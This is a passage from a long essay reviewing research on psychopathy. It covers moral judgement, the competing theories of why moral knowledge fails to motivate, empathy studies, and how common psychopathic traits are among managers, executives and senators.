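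Individual results ranged from −.41 in a sample of 90 offenders to .67 in a sample of 24 men from the community. Age may explain some of this variation. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?*, a post by researchers for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports wider abnormalities of moral reasoning in young offenders than researchers have found in psychopathic adults, and suggests that the adults may have learned to give acceptable answers. But Marshall and colleagues included only two adolescent samples, too few to settle the question, and in those the more psychopathic teenagers gave more typical answers (−.22).

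A bigger problem is that only about a tenth of the participants were offenders or psychiatric patients. Most were students or community volunteers who had filled in a questionnaire. Only two of the dilemma studies, with 80 people between them, used the PCL-R. The correlation was .02 in the study by Cima and colleagues and .33 in a study of 48 prisoners. So the meta-analysis is good evidence that mildly psychopathic people judge much as others do, but rather weak evidence about people who would get the diagnosis. Marshall and colleagues found no significant difference between types of sample, but they had few samples to compare.

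In a later study, *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*, Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017) gave 191 American undergraduates two psychopathy questionnaires and the Defining Issues Test, which is based on Kohlberg's theory. Students who described themselves as selfish, uncaring and manipulative relied less on principled reasons (−.29), and controlling for verbal intelligence hardly changed this. Impulsive students did no worse than others (.03). On the other questionnaire, coldheartedness also made little difference (−.08), while bolder students relied slightly less on principled reasons (−.18).

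The −.29 result is one of the clearer findings in this literature, but it is not very surprising. People who say on one questionnaire that they put themselves first are likely to find self-interested reasons more persuasive on the next. The study also isn't independent confirmation of the meta-analysis, which already included its data.

### Frightening people, and breaking rules to no purpose

Psychopaths may make most moral judgements normally and go wrong only on certain kinds. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, looked for such a problem in judgements about causing fear. Almost everyone has learned that injuring people is wrong, so a person could condemn an assault just by recalling that rule. The rule about frightening someone without physically harming them is less established.

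To separate harm from fear, they wrote several versions of the same scene. A stranger in a park points at you and laughs, and there are rocks at your feet. In the harm version, you wait until he has passed and knock him unconscious before he notices anything. In the fear version, you shout, he sees the throw coming and flinches, and the rock misses him by an inch, as you intended. In other versions, he is both frightened and hurt, or the rock flies past behind his back unnoticed.

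The less psychopathic participants thought it worse to scare the man with a near miss than to miss him without his noticing. The more psychopathic participants' ratings of the two cases didn't differ significantly, even though they rated his fear just as high as the others did. They condemned injuring him about as firmly as everyone else.

This result would be important if it held up in people with high PCL-R scores, but so far it comes from small groups of students and local residents, 39 in one study and 51 in the second. More psychopathic people tended to find everything more acceptable, and after Cardinale and Marsh corrected for this, psychopathy scores had no linear relationship with judgements about causing fear. The difference appeared when they split each group at its median score and compared the halves, though in the second group it just missed significance (p = .052). "High psychopathy"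 here means the upper half of a mostly student sample. Tolerance for frightening people was most closely related to impulsive antisociality, not to the cold, fearless traits that the theory would suggest.

Similarly, Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that offenders with psychopathy judged accidental harm to be more permissible than other offenders did. When harm is accidental, the intention is innocent, so only the victim's suffering counts against the act. A person who doesn't feel much about that suffering has little reason to condemn the act.

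Answers to the sacrificial dilemmas don't show people's reasons. Someone may approve of pushing the man off the footbridge because he cares about the five people, because he is indifferent to the rule against killing, or because he generally prefers acting to doing nothing. The CNI model separates these explanations by using four versions of each dilemma. A moral norm either forbids or requires the action, and the action does either more good than harm or more harm than good. Researchers use the pattern of answers to estimate three probabilities. A person answers according to the consequences with probability C. If he doesn't, he follows the norm with probability N. If he does neither, he prefers inaction with probability I.

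In the standard dilemma, where the norm forbids an action that would do more good than harm, the probability of a yes is C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). A person with C = .4, N = .5 and I = .5 and another with C = .1, N = 0 and I = .5 would both say yes 55 per cent of the time, so an ordinary study would rate them as equally utilitarian. If the forbidden action does more harm than good, the first term disappears, and the first person says yes 15 per cent of the time and the second 45 per cent. The second person's answers change little because the consequences have little effect on them.

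In *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* (2022), Luke, Neumann and Gawronski applied the model to 443 people. Those with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to moral norms, and this link was specific to the interpersonal and emotional traits. Psychopathy was not reliably related to sensitivity to consequences or to the preference for inaction. So when psychopathic people choose to sacrifice someone, it is probably because they give less weight to the rule against it, not because they care more about the greater good.

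Psychopathic people may not fully know how much a moral rule matters to others. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research with the model, describes an experiment with American online workers that bears on this. Some participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathic people differed only in their own standards, they should have predicted society's answers as well as anyone. The review concludes that they differed both in their own standards and in their understanding of what society considers right. That is a reason not to assume that their moral knowledge is fully intact, although society's view of a strange dilemma is much harder to guess than its view of hitting a waiter.

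In *Moral identity in psychopathy* (2010), Andrea Glenn and colleagues studied how much being a moral person matters to people. Participants in a large online sample read a list of traits such as caring, fair and honest, and said how central these were to their sense of who they are. People with more psychopathic traits cared less about having these moral traits. In a second study, this held regardless of how they answered moral dilemmas, so their judgements about what is right don't seem to account for it. However, the finding relies on two questionnaires that partly measure the same thing. For example, someone who says on a psychopathy scale that he enjoys deceiving people is unlikely to say that honesty is central to who he is.

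### Is there a moral deficit at all?

Some critics think the whole search has failed. In *Philosophers on Psychopaths* (2017), Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths argued that philosophers had built theories of morality and responsibility on a selective reading of mixed results. With the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, they later reviewed the evidence for the common beliefs that people with high PCL-R scores are dangerous, untreatable and without conscience, and found it inadequate for all three. In his book *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Larsen argues that research has not supported the diagnosis and that courts and prisons should not rely on it.

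Their case is strong on moral judgement. If psychopaths were a distinct kind of person with no moral sense, simple tests should easily tell them apart from other people. Instead, average scores differ slightly, the studies contradict one another, and the narrower findings about fear and norms come mostly from people nobody would diagnose as psychopaths. Psychopaths' criminal records aren't independent evidence either, at least when the PCL-R is used to identify them, because it counts crime towards the score.

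Defenders of the diagnosis can reply that it never implied ignorance of right and wrong. Hare himself describes psychopaths as rational people who know what they are doing. Marshall and colleagues, one of whom helped to create the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, suggest that psychopaths may understand morality but lack concern or empathy, or have trouble controlling their impulses. If so, we would expect tests of moral judgement to show only a weak link with psychopathy, as they do.

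Another defence is that total scores hide effects. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that, among 60 offenders, different parts of the PCL-R predicted opposite answers to sacrificial dilemmas. These effects could cancel out in the total score. Marshall and colleagues found little sign of differences between the parts on Kohlberg's tests, but few studies had reported the parts separately. If this defence is right, it also counts against treating psychopaths as one kind of person with one moral deficit.

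The first reply is better, but it changes what the defenders have to show. The claim that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care needs evidence about caring, which tests of moral judgement don't provide. Cima and colleagues put "don't care" in their title, but their dilemmas measured only what people said they would do. They inferred indifference from the offenders' diagnosis and crimes. Glenn's study comes closer, but it relied on people describing themselves. The sceptics have a good case against a large deficit in moral knowledge, but they haven't shown that psychopaths are as moved by what they know as other people are.

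### What the tests leave out

In almost all of these experiments, participants make moral judgments about imaginary strangers. *Unfair offers, unfair offenders?* points out that they are detached from the situation and have nothing to gain or lose, even when the question is "Would you do it?" A thief, for example, can condemn stealing in a story without giving up anything he wants.

The tests also don't require people to examine their own aims, which is what moral reflection means. Kohlberg's measure comes closest because it deals with people's reasons. But those reasons concern a man with a dying wife, and the Defining Issues Test supplies them in advance. A swindler could rank human rights above self-interest in that man's case without considering how either applies to the pensioners he is robbing. To measure his reflection, a psychologist would have to ask him about the pensioners, raise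 a serious objection, and see whether he changed his plans.

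## Why does knowing a moral rule fail to move them?

Most people who know that an act is wrong feel at least some reluctance to do it. Psychopathic people seem to feel less, although they know the common moral rules fairly well. The psychologist James Blair attributes this to a fault in emotion, the psychologist Joseph Newman to a fault in attention, and the philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Heidi Maibom to a fault in practical reasoning, the ability to work out what to do and then do it. A psychopath could be a sound strategist who doesn't care about other people if Blair is right, but not if Kennett is, because on her account the same fault weakens both his morality and his strategy.

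### Learning from other people's distress

Blair's explanation begins in childhood. When a toddler hits another child, the other child cries. Most toddlers find the crying unpleasant, and after enough episodes the thought of hitting brings back that feeling, so they hold off even when no adult is watching. Talking in class doesn't make anyone cry, so it never acquires the same feeling. This would explain why children think hitting, unlike talking, is wrong even if the teacher allows it. In a future psychopath, Blair argues, other people's distress isn't unpleasant enough for this learning to happen. The child knows hitting is against the rules only because adults told him so.

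Reduced emotional experience is perhaps the most widely reported finding in research on psychopathy, according to *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (Shane and Groat, 2018). Some of the best evidence concerns responses to threat. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (2019) pooled studies of male offenders and analysed the two PCL-R factors separately. Men with higher Factor 1 scores responded less to threat (r = −.22, from 12 studies with 1,112 participants), while Factor 2 scores made no difference (r = −.005, from nine studies with 801). In a random pair of men, the one with the higher Factor 1 score would show the weaker response about 57 per cent of the time. The effect is modest, but it is linked to the cold and manipulative traits that Factor 1 measures, as Blair's account requires.

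Maibom points out that many experiments on empathy measure sweating and startle, which are signs of stress or fear, whereas compassion is a warm and caring feeling. When researchers ask psychopathic people about their compassion, the answers are often normal. *Emotional Empathy and Psychopathy in Offenders* (Domes, Hollerbach and colleagues, 2013) tested 90 offenders, 28 of them with high PCL-R scores. Maibom counts it among four studies in which psychopathic people reported ordinary levels of concern for others. They may have been lying, or they may not know what other people mean by concern.

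Blair's theory is also about children, but most of the evidence comes from grown men. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem and colleagues, 2021) describes a rare study that followed children from the age of one or two until they were 23. Toddlers who showed little concern for others were no more likely to have antisocial personality disorder as adults. Toddlers who reacted to others' distress with anger or hostility later had more of the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy. This only partly fits Blair's theory, because a toddler who gets angry at crying evidently finds it unpleasant.

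### What falls outside the goal

Newman thinks that psychopathic people have trouble taking in information unrelated to their current goal. When most people are pursuing a reward and something starts to go wrong, they pause and reconsider, which Newman calls "response modulation".

In one of his experiments, prisoners played a computer card game for money. At first nearly every card won, but the odds got steadily worse, so it made sense to stop partway through. Psychopathic prisoners kept playing long after they should have stopped. When the game showed them their recent results and made them wait a few seconds before the next card, they did about as well as the other prisoners.

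A burglar with the same problem might know that he is frightening the woman in the hallway, and might be capable of pity. But he is looking for the jewellery, and her fear doesn't register as a reason to stop. Newman and his colleagues explain psychopaths' apparent fearlessness in a similar way. They found that psychopathic offenders reacted normally to a threat when the task made them attend to it, and weakly when it directed their attention elsewhere. If that is generally true, some of the evidence for Blair's theory supports Newman's instead.

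Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, pooled 94 samples with 7,340 participants and found that psychopathic people did worse on tests of response modulation (r = .20, or 0.41 standard deviations). The deficit was associated with both dimensions of psychopathy and appeared on both emotional and neutral tasks. This is evidence for Newman's account, since Blair's account of what goes wrong in childhood gives no reason to expect trouble with neutral tasks.

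But Smith and Lilienfeld also found signs, using two methods, that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The size of the effect varied with factors including the task, the measure of psychopathy and the participants' anxiety. Smith and Lilienfeld judged the theory inconsistent with several replicated findings and unlikely, at least in its present form, to explain psychopathy as a whole.

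The theory also fits some crimes much better than others. A swindler who spends months befriending a pensioner focuses on her trust and loneliness throughout, because his plan depends on them, but they still don't give him a reason to leave her alone.

### Caring about next year

Kennett and Maibom start from the harm psychopaths do to themselves. Hare describes a man who was buying beer for a party, found he had forgotten his wallet, and bludgeoned the shopkeeper to avoid paying. Besides harming the shopkeeper, he risked years in prison for some beer.

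Kennett thinks these people don't properly understand what it is to have an end. Having an end is more than wanting something now. A man whose end is to stay out of prison has to accept that he will still have a reason to avoid crime tomorrow, when he wants something else more. If someone sees no lasting reasons even in his own future interests, it is not surprising that he sees none in other people's.

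Maibom draws on Newman's research to make a less sweeping claim. People who are absorbed in a goal and can't keep much else in mind will overlook something, which may be the law, the victim's welfare or their own plans for next year.

The planning deficits described earlier support this view, as do experiments in which psychopathic people learn that a choice is rewarded and then have more trouble than others giving it up when the rewards stop. Blair himself now accepts that psychopathy affects decision-making as well as emotion. In an experiment by Arielle Baskin-Sommers and her colleagues, reported by Dolan (2017) in *Yale scientist*, people with more psychopathic traits felt at least as much regret as others when a gamble went badly, but they didn't use the prospect of regret to choose better.

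Burghart and colleagues linked planning deficits mainly to the impulsive and antisocial traits of psychopathy rather than to coldness, though the pattern was less clear on the PCL-R. If poor practical reasoning made people indifferent to others, the coldest people should be among the worst planners. Many people also act on impulse, abandon their plans and miss obvious warnings without being callous. Poor practical reasoning could explain why someone fails to act on the concern he has, but not why he has so little.

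These theories may be right about different people. Many researchers now distinguish calm, cold psychopaths from anxious, hot-tempered ones. Blair's theory fits the cold ones better, while poor planning is a more natural explanation for the hot-tempered ones. A study that reports only total PCL-R scores combines the two groups.

### Can they do it when they try?

If psychopaths don't respond to other people's pain, they may be unable to, or they may need prompting. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) tried to find out which by scanning the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men.

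TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* describes a study in which men watched film clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The men first watched the clips as they would a favourite film, and later were told to try to feel what the people in them were feeling. The researchers also touched and hit the men's own hands to find out which brain regions responded. When the psychopathic offenders simply watched the clips, those regions responded less than in the comparison group. When they tried to empathise, the difference shrank markedly.

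Christian Keysers, one of the researchers, concluded that psychopaths have "a switch to turn it on and off", according to The Scientist's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*. His conclusion goes further than the data. The groups were about as small as those in the Dutch dilemma study, so a considerable deficit could have gone undetected. The brain regions involved are also active in many things besides empathy.

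Shane and Groat found a similar pattern with different pictures and instructions. They scanned the brains of 67 people on probation or parole who were looking at pictures of snakes, dead bodies and people crying. Fifteen of them had scored at least 30 on the PCL-R. When participants just looked at the pictures, these 15 showed weaker responses than the others in several regions related to emotion. When participants were told to increase whatever emotion the picture gave them, Shane and Groat found no region in which the 15 responded less than the others. Mental effort alone probably doesn't explain this, because trying to increase an emotion produced more activity in emotional regions than trying to reduce it. Arbuckle and Shane had earlier found that trying to feel concern for people in pain also reduced or removed the difference.

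The 15 men and women with the highest scores had normal responses in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and emotional learning, even when they were just watching. This doesn't fit easily with Blair's argument that a poorly functioning amygdala is central to psychopathy.

The largest of these experiments suggests the opposite. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 prisoners, 37 of them with PCL-R scores of at least 30. The prisoners looked at pictures of people in painful situations and imagined that the pain was either their own or someone else's. The most psychopathic prisoners responded fairly normally when they imagined the pain as their own. But when the prisoners imagined someone else in pain, those with higher Factor 1 scores had weaker responses in the amygdala and in the insula,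 a region involved in feeling pain. So instructing them to take another person's perspective wasn't enough to produce a normal response.

*Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* reports another result that counts against Keysers's switch theory. The experiment measured brain waves while people looked at hands and feet in painful situations. Callous people had a weaker response than others when told to focus on how concerned they felt, but a normal response when they focused on how much it would hurt. The switch theory would instead predict a smaller deficit when people try to feel concern.

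Perhaps the wording matters, and trying to feel what someone feels works where imagining his pain doesn't. The experiments are too few and too different from one another to settle this, but they make it hard to believe that psychopaths can't respond emotionally to unpleasant scenes at all. It remains uncertain whether psychopaths can raise their concern for another person to a normal level.

Even if psychopaths really can switch empathy on, that might not explain much about their callousness. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence that autistic people's brain responses to others can also be abnormal when they simply watch and relatively normal when they are told to empathise. Most autistic people aren't callous or manipulative, so something else must distinguish psychopaths.

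Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, tested whether prisoners work out what someone else sees without being asked to. Prisoners looked at a picture of a figure in a room with dots on the walls. They could see all the dots, but the figure had its back to some of them. On some trials the prisoners had to say how many dots the figure could see, which requires deliberate perspective-taking, and on others how many they could see themselves. Most people are slower to report their own view when the figure sees a different number, as if they can't help working out what it sees.

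The more psychopathic prisoners were about as good as the others at saying what the figure saw. But when they reported what they saw themselves, the figure's view slowed them down less. Prisoners who were slowed down less also tended to have more assault charges.

Chang and colleagues, one of whom also worked on this experiment, think the result helps explain how the same person can be a skilled con artist and oblivious to others in everyday life. He can think about a victim's mind deliberately, as a con requires. The idea is attractive, but the dot task is much simpler than a con. Song and colleagues found in a meta-analysis that psychopathic people do slightly worse on tasks where they are asked directly about other people's minds, so their deliberate mind-reading isn't quite normal either.

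It is also unclear whether the task measures perspective-taking. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, a student project at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that an arrow can slow people down much as a human figure does, though an arrow can't see. It also notes that only Drayton and colleagues had used the task to study psychopathy by then. The title of a paper on tests of children and adults, *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task*, adds to the doubt. If the figure works like an arrow, the psychopathic prisoners were just better at ignoring an irrelevant pointer, as Newman would predict.

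### What philosophers have made of them

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral judgement comes from feeling, as sentimentalists such as David Hume thought, or from reason, as rationalists such as Immanuel Kant thought. Shaun Nichols (2004) used psychopaths as evidence for sentimentalism. He argued that psychopaths can reason, but Blair's experiment seemed to show that they don't distinguish moral rules from conventions. They also respond weakly to others' suffering. Nichols concluded that ordinary moral judgement combines knowledge of rules with an emotional response that gives some rules their special force.

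His argument depends heavily on that one small experiment, and later research gives it little support. Kennett and Maibom dispute the other half of his argument, that psychopaths reason normally about what to do. If psychopaths reason badly about this too, their moral failings may come from their reasoning, and they are not a counterexample to rationalism.

Kennett also compares psychopaths with autistic people, many of whom find it hard to share others' feelings but care a great deal about doing the right thing. She argues that if moral concern came from empathy, autistic people should lack it too. But Keysers and colleagues discuss evidence suggesting that autistic people respond normally once something prompts them to, which would weaken her argument.

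Maibom doubts that studying psychopaths can settle whether moral judgment depends on reason or emotion. Fear helps people learn from their mistakes, so a person who feels too little of it will make bad decisions. Rationalists can count that as a failure of reasoning, but sentimentalists can reply that fear is an emotion. Damasio's patient Elliot lost both his feelings and his ability to make plans, so each side can cite his case too.

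Other philosophers deny that psychopaths make real moral judgements. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that they can state moral rules without appreciating them. He and his collaborators gave prisoners a task that measures how words such as "murder" influence a person's next response in less than a second. Words for moral wrongs automatically triggered negative responses in less psychopathic prisoners, but this effect was much weaker or absent in more psychopathic prisoners, even though other unpleasant things still triggered negative responses in them. Sinnott-Armstrong believes that this kind of reaction is part of appreciating that an act is wrong, and that psychopaths should therefore qualify for the insanity defence or something like it.

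This is compatible with his earlier forced-choice study with Aharoni and Kiehl, since a person can sort acts correctly without reacting to them. But it is doubtful that a missing reaction means a missing judgement. Sinnott-Armstrong compares his method with tests of implicit racial bias, which often detect automatic negative reactions in people who sincerely believe in equality. Those people still judge racism to be wrong. A psychopath might likewise judge murder to be wrong without reacting automatically to the word.

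These disagreements change what a clever, callous person is an example of:

- If Blair is right, such a person may be close to a clean case of strategy without moral motivation. Even then, a weak response to threat could make him slow to notice dangers to himself.
- If Newman is right, he misses signs that his plan is failing for the same reason that he misses his victim's fear. Some of his concern for others might return if something drew his attention to them.
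- If Kennett is right, his strategy and his morality fail together. He then gives no support to the idea that practical reason can be fully intact without morality, and a rationalist could even cite him as evidence for the opposite.
- If Sinnott-Armstrong is right, he has intelligence and a moral vocabulary but makes no moral judgements. He is then no example of someone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong and is unmoved, which is what many philosophers wanted psychopaths to be.

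The evidence best supports a mixture of the emotional and attention theories, each of which explains a little. Kennett's version of the practical-reason theory claims too much, because the deficits measured in most psychopathic people are mild. But she and Maibom are right that people with high PCL-R scores aren't clear examples of people who can strategize well but lack morality, because many of them also manage their own lives badly.

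A better test would use people who are cold and manipulative but not impulsive. Researchers would have to check that these people plan well over months and change plans that stop working, and then find out whether they care at all about other people's interests. If they plan well and still don't care, poor practical reasoning can't explain their indifference.

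## Do people with psychopathic traits rise in business and politics?

A cold, manipulative person who isn't impulsive ought to have better career prospects than most of the men in prison studies. Psychologists call such people "successful psychopaths", though success can mean anything from staying out of prison to running a company. Psychologists have three ideas about how these people differ from psychopathic prisoners. Successful psychopaths may have every psychopathic trait in a milder form. They may have the same temperament as the prisoners, but enough self-control to restrain it when acting on it would harm their interests. Or they may have a different mixture of traits, with plenty of boldness and little impulsiveness.

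If the milder-form account is right, the successful psychopath does well because he isn't very psychopathic, so he is a poor example of a clever person without a conscience. Little evidence favors any one account over the others. *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density* reports denser tissue in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning and self-control. It offers this as preliminary support for the different-mixture account, but denser tissue there would fit the self-control account equally well.

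### Managers on the checklist

In 2002, Robert Hare made an offhand remark to a questioner at a police conference that not all psychopaths are in prison and "Some are in the Boardroom". Within days, newspapers around the world were reporting this as a revelation. At the time, only anecdotes and a few small studies supported it.

*Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) provided the first substantial data. Babiak was a consultant to seven US companies that had picked 203 managers and other professionals for management development, which is training for employees a company thinks are worth investing in. He interviewed them all, watched them at work, talked to their bosses, colleagues and subordinates, and scored them on the PCL-R himself. He left out two items about criminal records and scaled up the scores on the remaining items.

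The managers scored an average of 3.6 out of 40, compared with about 22 for male offenders. Four-fifths of the managers scored 3 or less, but nine scored at least 25, and eight of those nine (3.9 per cent of all the managers) reached the usual cut-off of 30.

These eight fit neither the milder-form account nor the picture of a cold but controlled schemer. A scaled score of 30 on 18 items requires 27 raw points. Items outside Factor 2 can contribute at most 20 of those, so each of the eight had at least 7 points for impulsive, irresponsible or antisocial behaviour.

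Babiak's ratings may have exaggerated how psychopathic some managers were. Only one person scored between 25 and 30, but if psychopathy comes in degrees, more people should score just below the cut-off of 30 than above it. Perhaps Babiak tended to rate people high on everything once he had decided they were psychopaths. Nobody else scored the managers independently, and Babiak and colleagues acknowledge that this could have introduced bias.

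The companies also had their own assessments of most of these people. Five to ten colleagues, usually chosen by the person, had rated his skills anonymously, and his boss had appraised his performance.

| Company rating | Correlation with PCL-R score |
| --- | --- |
| Communication | .33 |
| Strategic thinking | .30 |
| Creativity | .27 |
| Leadership | .04 |
| Performance appraisal | −.41 |
| Management style | −.49 |
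| Being a team player | −.71 |

All of these except leadership are statistically significant. Babiak and colleagues conclude that psychopathy has more to do with style than with substance.

The .30 correlation for strategic thinking largely reflects small differences among managers with almost no psychopathic traits, because this kind of correlation depends on rank order and most of the managers scored between 0 and 3. It therefore doesn't show that psychopathic managers are good strategists. When Babiak and colleagues compared the nine highest scorers with everyone else, the nine had better ratings for communication and significantly worse ones for everything else, including strategic thinking. The raters were also judging an impression, and Babiak and colleagues point out that a lack of realistic goals can be mistaken for vision if someone describes it in the right business language.

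The negative correlations between PCL-R scores and appraisals may be overstated. Babiak had talked to the managers' bosses and colleagues before he scored the managers, so a boss who disliked a manager could have both lowered that manager's appraisal and raised his PCL-R score.

PCL-R scores were unrelated to rank or to whether the company considered someone a high-potential candidate. The nine high scorers included two vice-presidents and two directors. So some very psychopathic people reach senior positions, but the study found no sign that they rose further than their colleagues. It also can't show whether psychopathic traits help people get noticed in the first place, because the companies had already selected everyone in it.

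### One executive in five?

In September 2016, news outlets around the world reported a much higher figure. Nathan Brooks, a doctoral student at Bond University in Australia, had told a psychology congress that 21 per cent of 261 corporate professionals had clinically significant psychopathic traits. The Independent reported that around one in five corporate bosses are psychopaths, about the same proportion as among prisoners, and other outlets said one in five CEOs.

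The 261 participants were supply professionals, not CEOs. ZME Science describes them as senior professionals in supply chain management in the United States, while Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, describe them as purchasing and supply professionals who belonged to an Australian organisation.

The participants filled in the Psychopathic Personality Inventory rather than being diagnosed, and the researchers counted everyone with a T-score of at least 65. T-scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about 7 per cent of the general population would score that high if scores followed a bell curve. In a group that averaged 57, 21 per cent would. Since boldness counts towards the score, a group of confident professionals could score well above average without being callous. The comparison with prisoners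 is also unfair, because the figure of about 15 per cent for male prisoners comes from the PCL-R, which has a much stricter cut-off.

Brooks and his supervisor, Katarina Fritzon, published a review paper with the one-in-five figure eight days after his talk. The journal retracted it in June 2017. According to Retraction Watch (2018), Fritzon had paraphrased passages from another student's dissertation, thinking they were from Brooks's. She blamed carelessness and said Brooks had done nothing wrong. The retraction was not prompted by a mistake in the data, so it gives little reason to doubt the 21 per cent figure, but there is a problem with what the figure measures.

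Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues were more cautious in *Problem personalities in the workplace*, a chapter from the same year. They noted how little research had tested whether psychopathic traits help people in business, although the idea was popular.

### How many psychopaths would one expect?

Whether 3.9 or 21 per cent is high depends on the rate in the general population. Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 16 samples with 11,497 people and found a rate of 4.5 per cent. But most of those studies used questionnaires with varying cut-offs, and seven of the samples were university students. In the studies that used the PCL-R or one of its versions, the rate was 1.2 per cent (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.7). This is the better estimate to compare with the rate among Babiak's managers, although the data behind it include those managers.

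Suppose that 5 per cent of adults are managers of the kind Babiak studied. A population of 100,000 adults would then include 5,000 managers and 1,200 psychopaths. If psychopaths were no more likely than other people to become managers, 60 of the managers would be psychopaths. At Babiak's rate of 3.9 per cent, about 200 would be, more than three times as many. Even so, 96 per cent of managers wouldn't be psychopaths, and only about one in six psychopaths would be a manager.

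If 21 per cent of the 5,000 managers were psychopaths, they would account for 1,050 of the 1,200 psychopaths in the population. Only 150 would be left among people in all other occupations, the unemployed and prisoners. By the PCL-R's definition, one boss in five can't be a psychopath unless psychopathy is far more common than the best estimate suggests.

Even the threefold difference is uncertain. With eight cases among 203 people, the true rate for such managers could easily be between 2 and 7.6 per cent, which overlaps with the interval for the general population. Part of the difference is also due to sex, because men made up 78 per cent of Babiak's sample and psychopathy is more than twice as common in men as in women. Adjusting for this raises the expected rate from 1.2 to about 1.5 per cent.

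Sanz-García and colleagues also report a rate of 12.9 per cent in organisations, based on only three samples: Babiak's managers, the supply professionals and the staff of an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of whom were low-level employees. The figure therefore adds little independent support for a high rate among executives.

Corporate scandals are no better evidence of how common psychopathic executives are. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* describes a study that applied the PCL-R to six chief executives, including Jeffrey Skilling of Enron and Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom. Courts convicted five of the six. The researchers had chosen them because their companies were at the centre of scandals, so the sample leaves out equally ruthless executives whose companies never made the news, as well as all the decent ones. The researchers also partly blamed the companies, whose weak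 ethical safeguards had encouraged the executives' worst tendencies.

### Getting the job and doing it well

Companies may promote psychopathic people because some psychopathic traits look like the qualities employers want in leaders, a theory Palmen (2021) discusses in *In Search of the Psychopathic Leader*. For example, charm can pass for charisma, and a lack of feeling for toughness. If this is right, psychopathic traits should help people get leadership positions more than they help them lead.

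*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019), a meta-analysis of 92 samples, covers both questions as well as transformational leadership, which means inspiring followers and helping them develop. The table gives the direction of the correlations with psychopathic tendencies.

| | Everyone | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Becoming a leader | weakly positive | weakly positive | almost none |
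| Leading effectively | weakly negative | weakly positive | negative |
| Transformational leadership | moderately negative | negative | negative |

The overall pattern fits the theory, but the effects are small. If psychopathic traits had a correlation of .10 with becoming a leader, and both followed a bell curve, about 2.0 per cent of the people in the top 5 per cent of leadership positions would be psychopaths, compared with 1.2 per cent of everyone. Landay and colleagues conclude that worries about psychopathic leaders may be overblown.

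How researchers measure leadership also matters. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* cites a meta-analysis in which psychopathy correlated with the number of leadership positions people had held, but not with whether their peers saw them as informal leaders. Psychopathic people may be better at impressing those who hand out jobs than those who work beside them. They may also change jobs more often, which would increase the number of positions they had held even if they had no talent for getting promoted. Some may also exaggerate their careers when researchers ask. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, an internet survey of 3,388 people, also looked at leadership and found mostly small associations.

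The differences between men and women are harder to interpret. According to Iowa State University (2018), the researchers measured effectiveness through ratings by supervisors, peers and subordinates, along with self-reports. Peter Harms, one of the researchers, sees a double standard in which people punish women for behaviour they tolerate in men. He may well be right, but psychopathic women could also be worse leaders than psychopathic men. Ratings alone can't separate the two explanations, because a biased rater and a bad leader both produce a low score. Objective results, such as sales or staff turnover, would help.

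Landay and colleagues also found small but consistent curved relationships in the data. Writing for general readers, Landay and Harms suggest that there may be an optimal level of psychopathic tendencies, because someone with very little boldness may avoid difficult decisions. This is a reason to want some boldness in a leader, but not necessarily any callousness. Leaders can make difficult decisions because they aren't afraid of the consequences or because they don't care whom they hurt. A total psychopathy score doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

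Studies of psychopathy at work are more informative when they separate its traits. *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?* divides psychopathy into boldness, meanness and disinhibition, and proposes that boldness is mostly useful at work while the other two do most of the harm. PsyPost's *Teams led by powerful but psychopathic leaders perform worse, study finds* (2023) describes a study in which leaders rated their own traits and their power over matters such as raises and promotions. Subordinates tended to rate their team's performance as worse when a mean leader had a lot of power. Promoting a mean person may therefore worsen a team's performance, although subordinates who dislike a powerful boss may also give the team low ratings out of resentment.

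### Senators and fund managers

For *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate*, the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues collected 502 video clips of 151 senators speaking on the Senate floor between 1989 and 1998. They used video because powerful people rarely fill in questionnaires. Assistants looked for signs of virtues such as courage and humility, and of vices such as emotional detachment and pleasure in others' misfortune, as Pacific Standard's *Virtue, Vice, and the U.S. Senate* explains. The researchers measured a senator's influence by how many colleagues co-sponsored his or her bills.

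Virtuous senators became more influential after they took on leadership roles. Senators who showed signs of vice, especially psychopathy, gained no influence or even lost some. Everyone in the study had already won a seat, so the result concerns how senators used leadership roles rather than who gets elected.

Co-sponsors are a reasonable measure of persuasion, but a ruthless senator may get his way by blocking other people's bills or threatening their funding, which this measure would miss. Floor speeches are also prepared performances. An assistant who sees emotional detachment in a three-minute clip on farm subsidies may be seeing either callousness or boredom with the topic.

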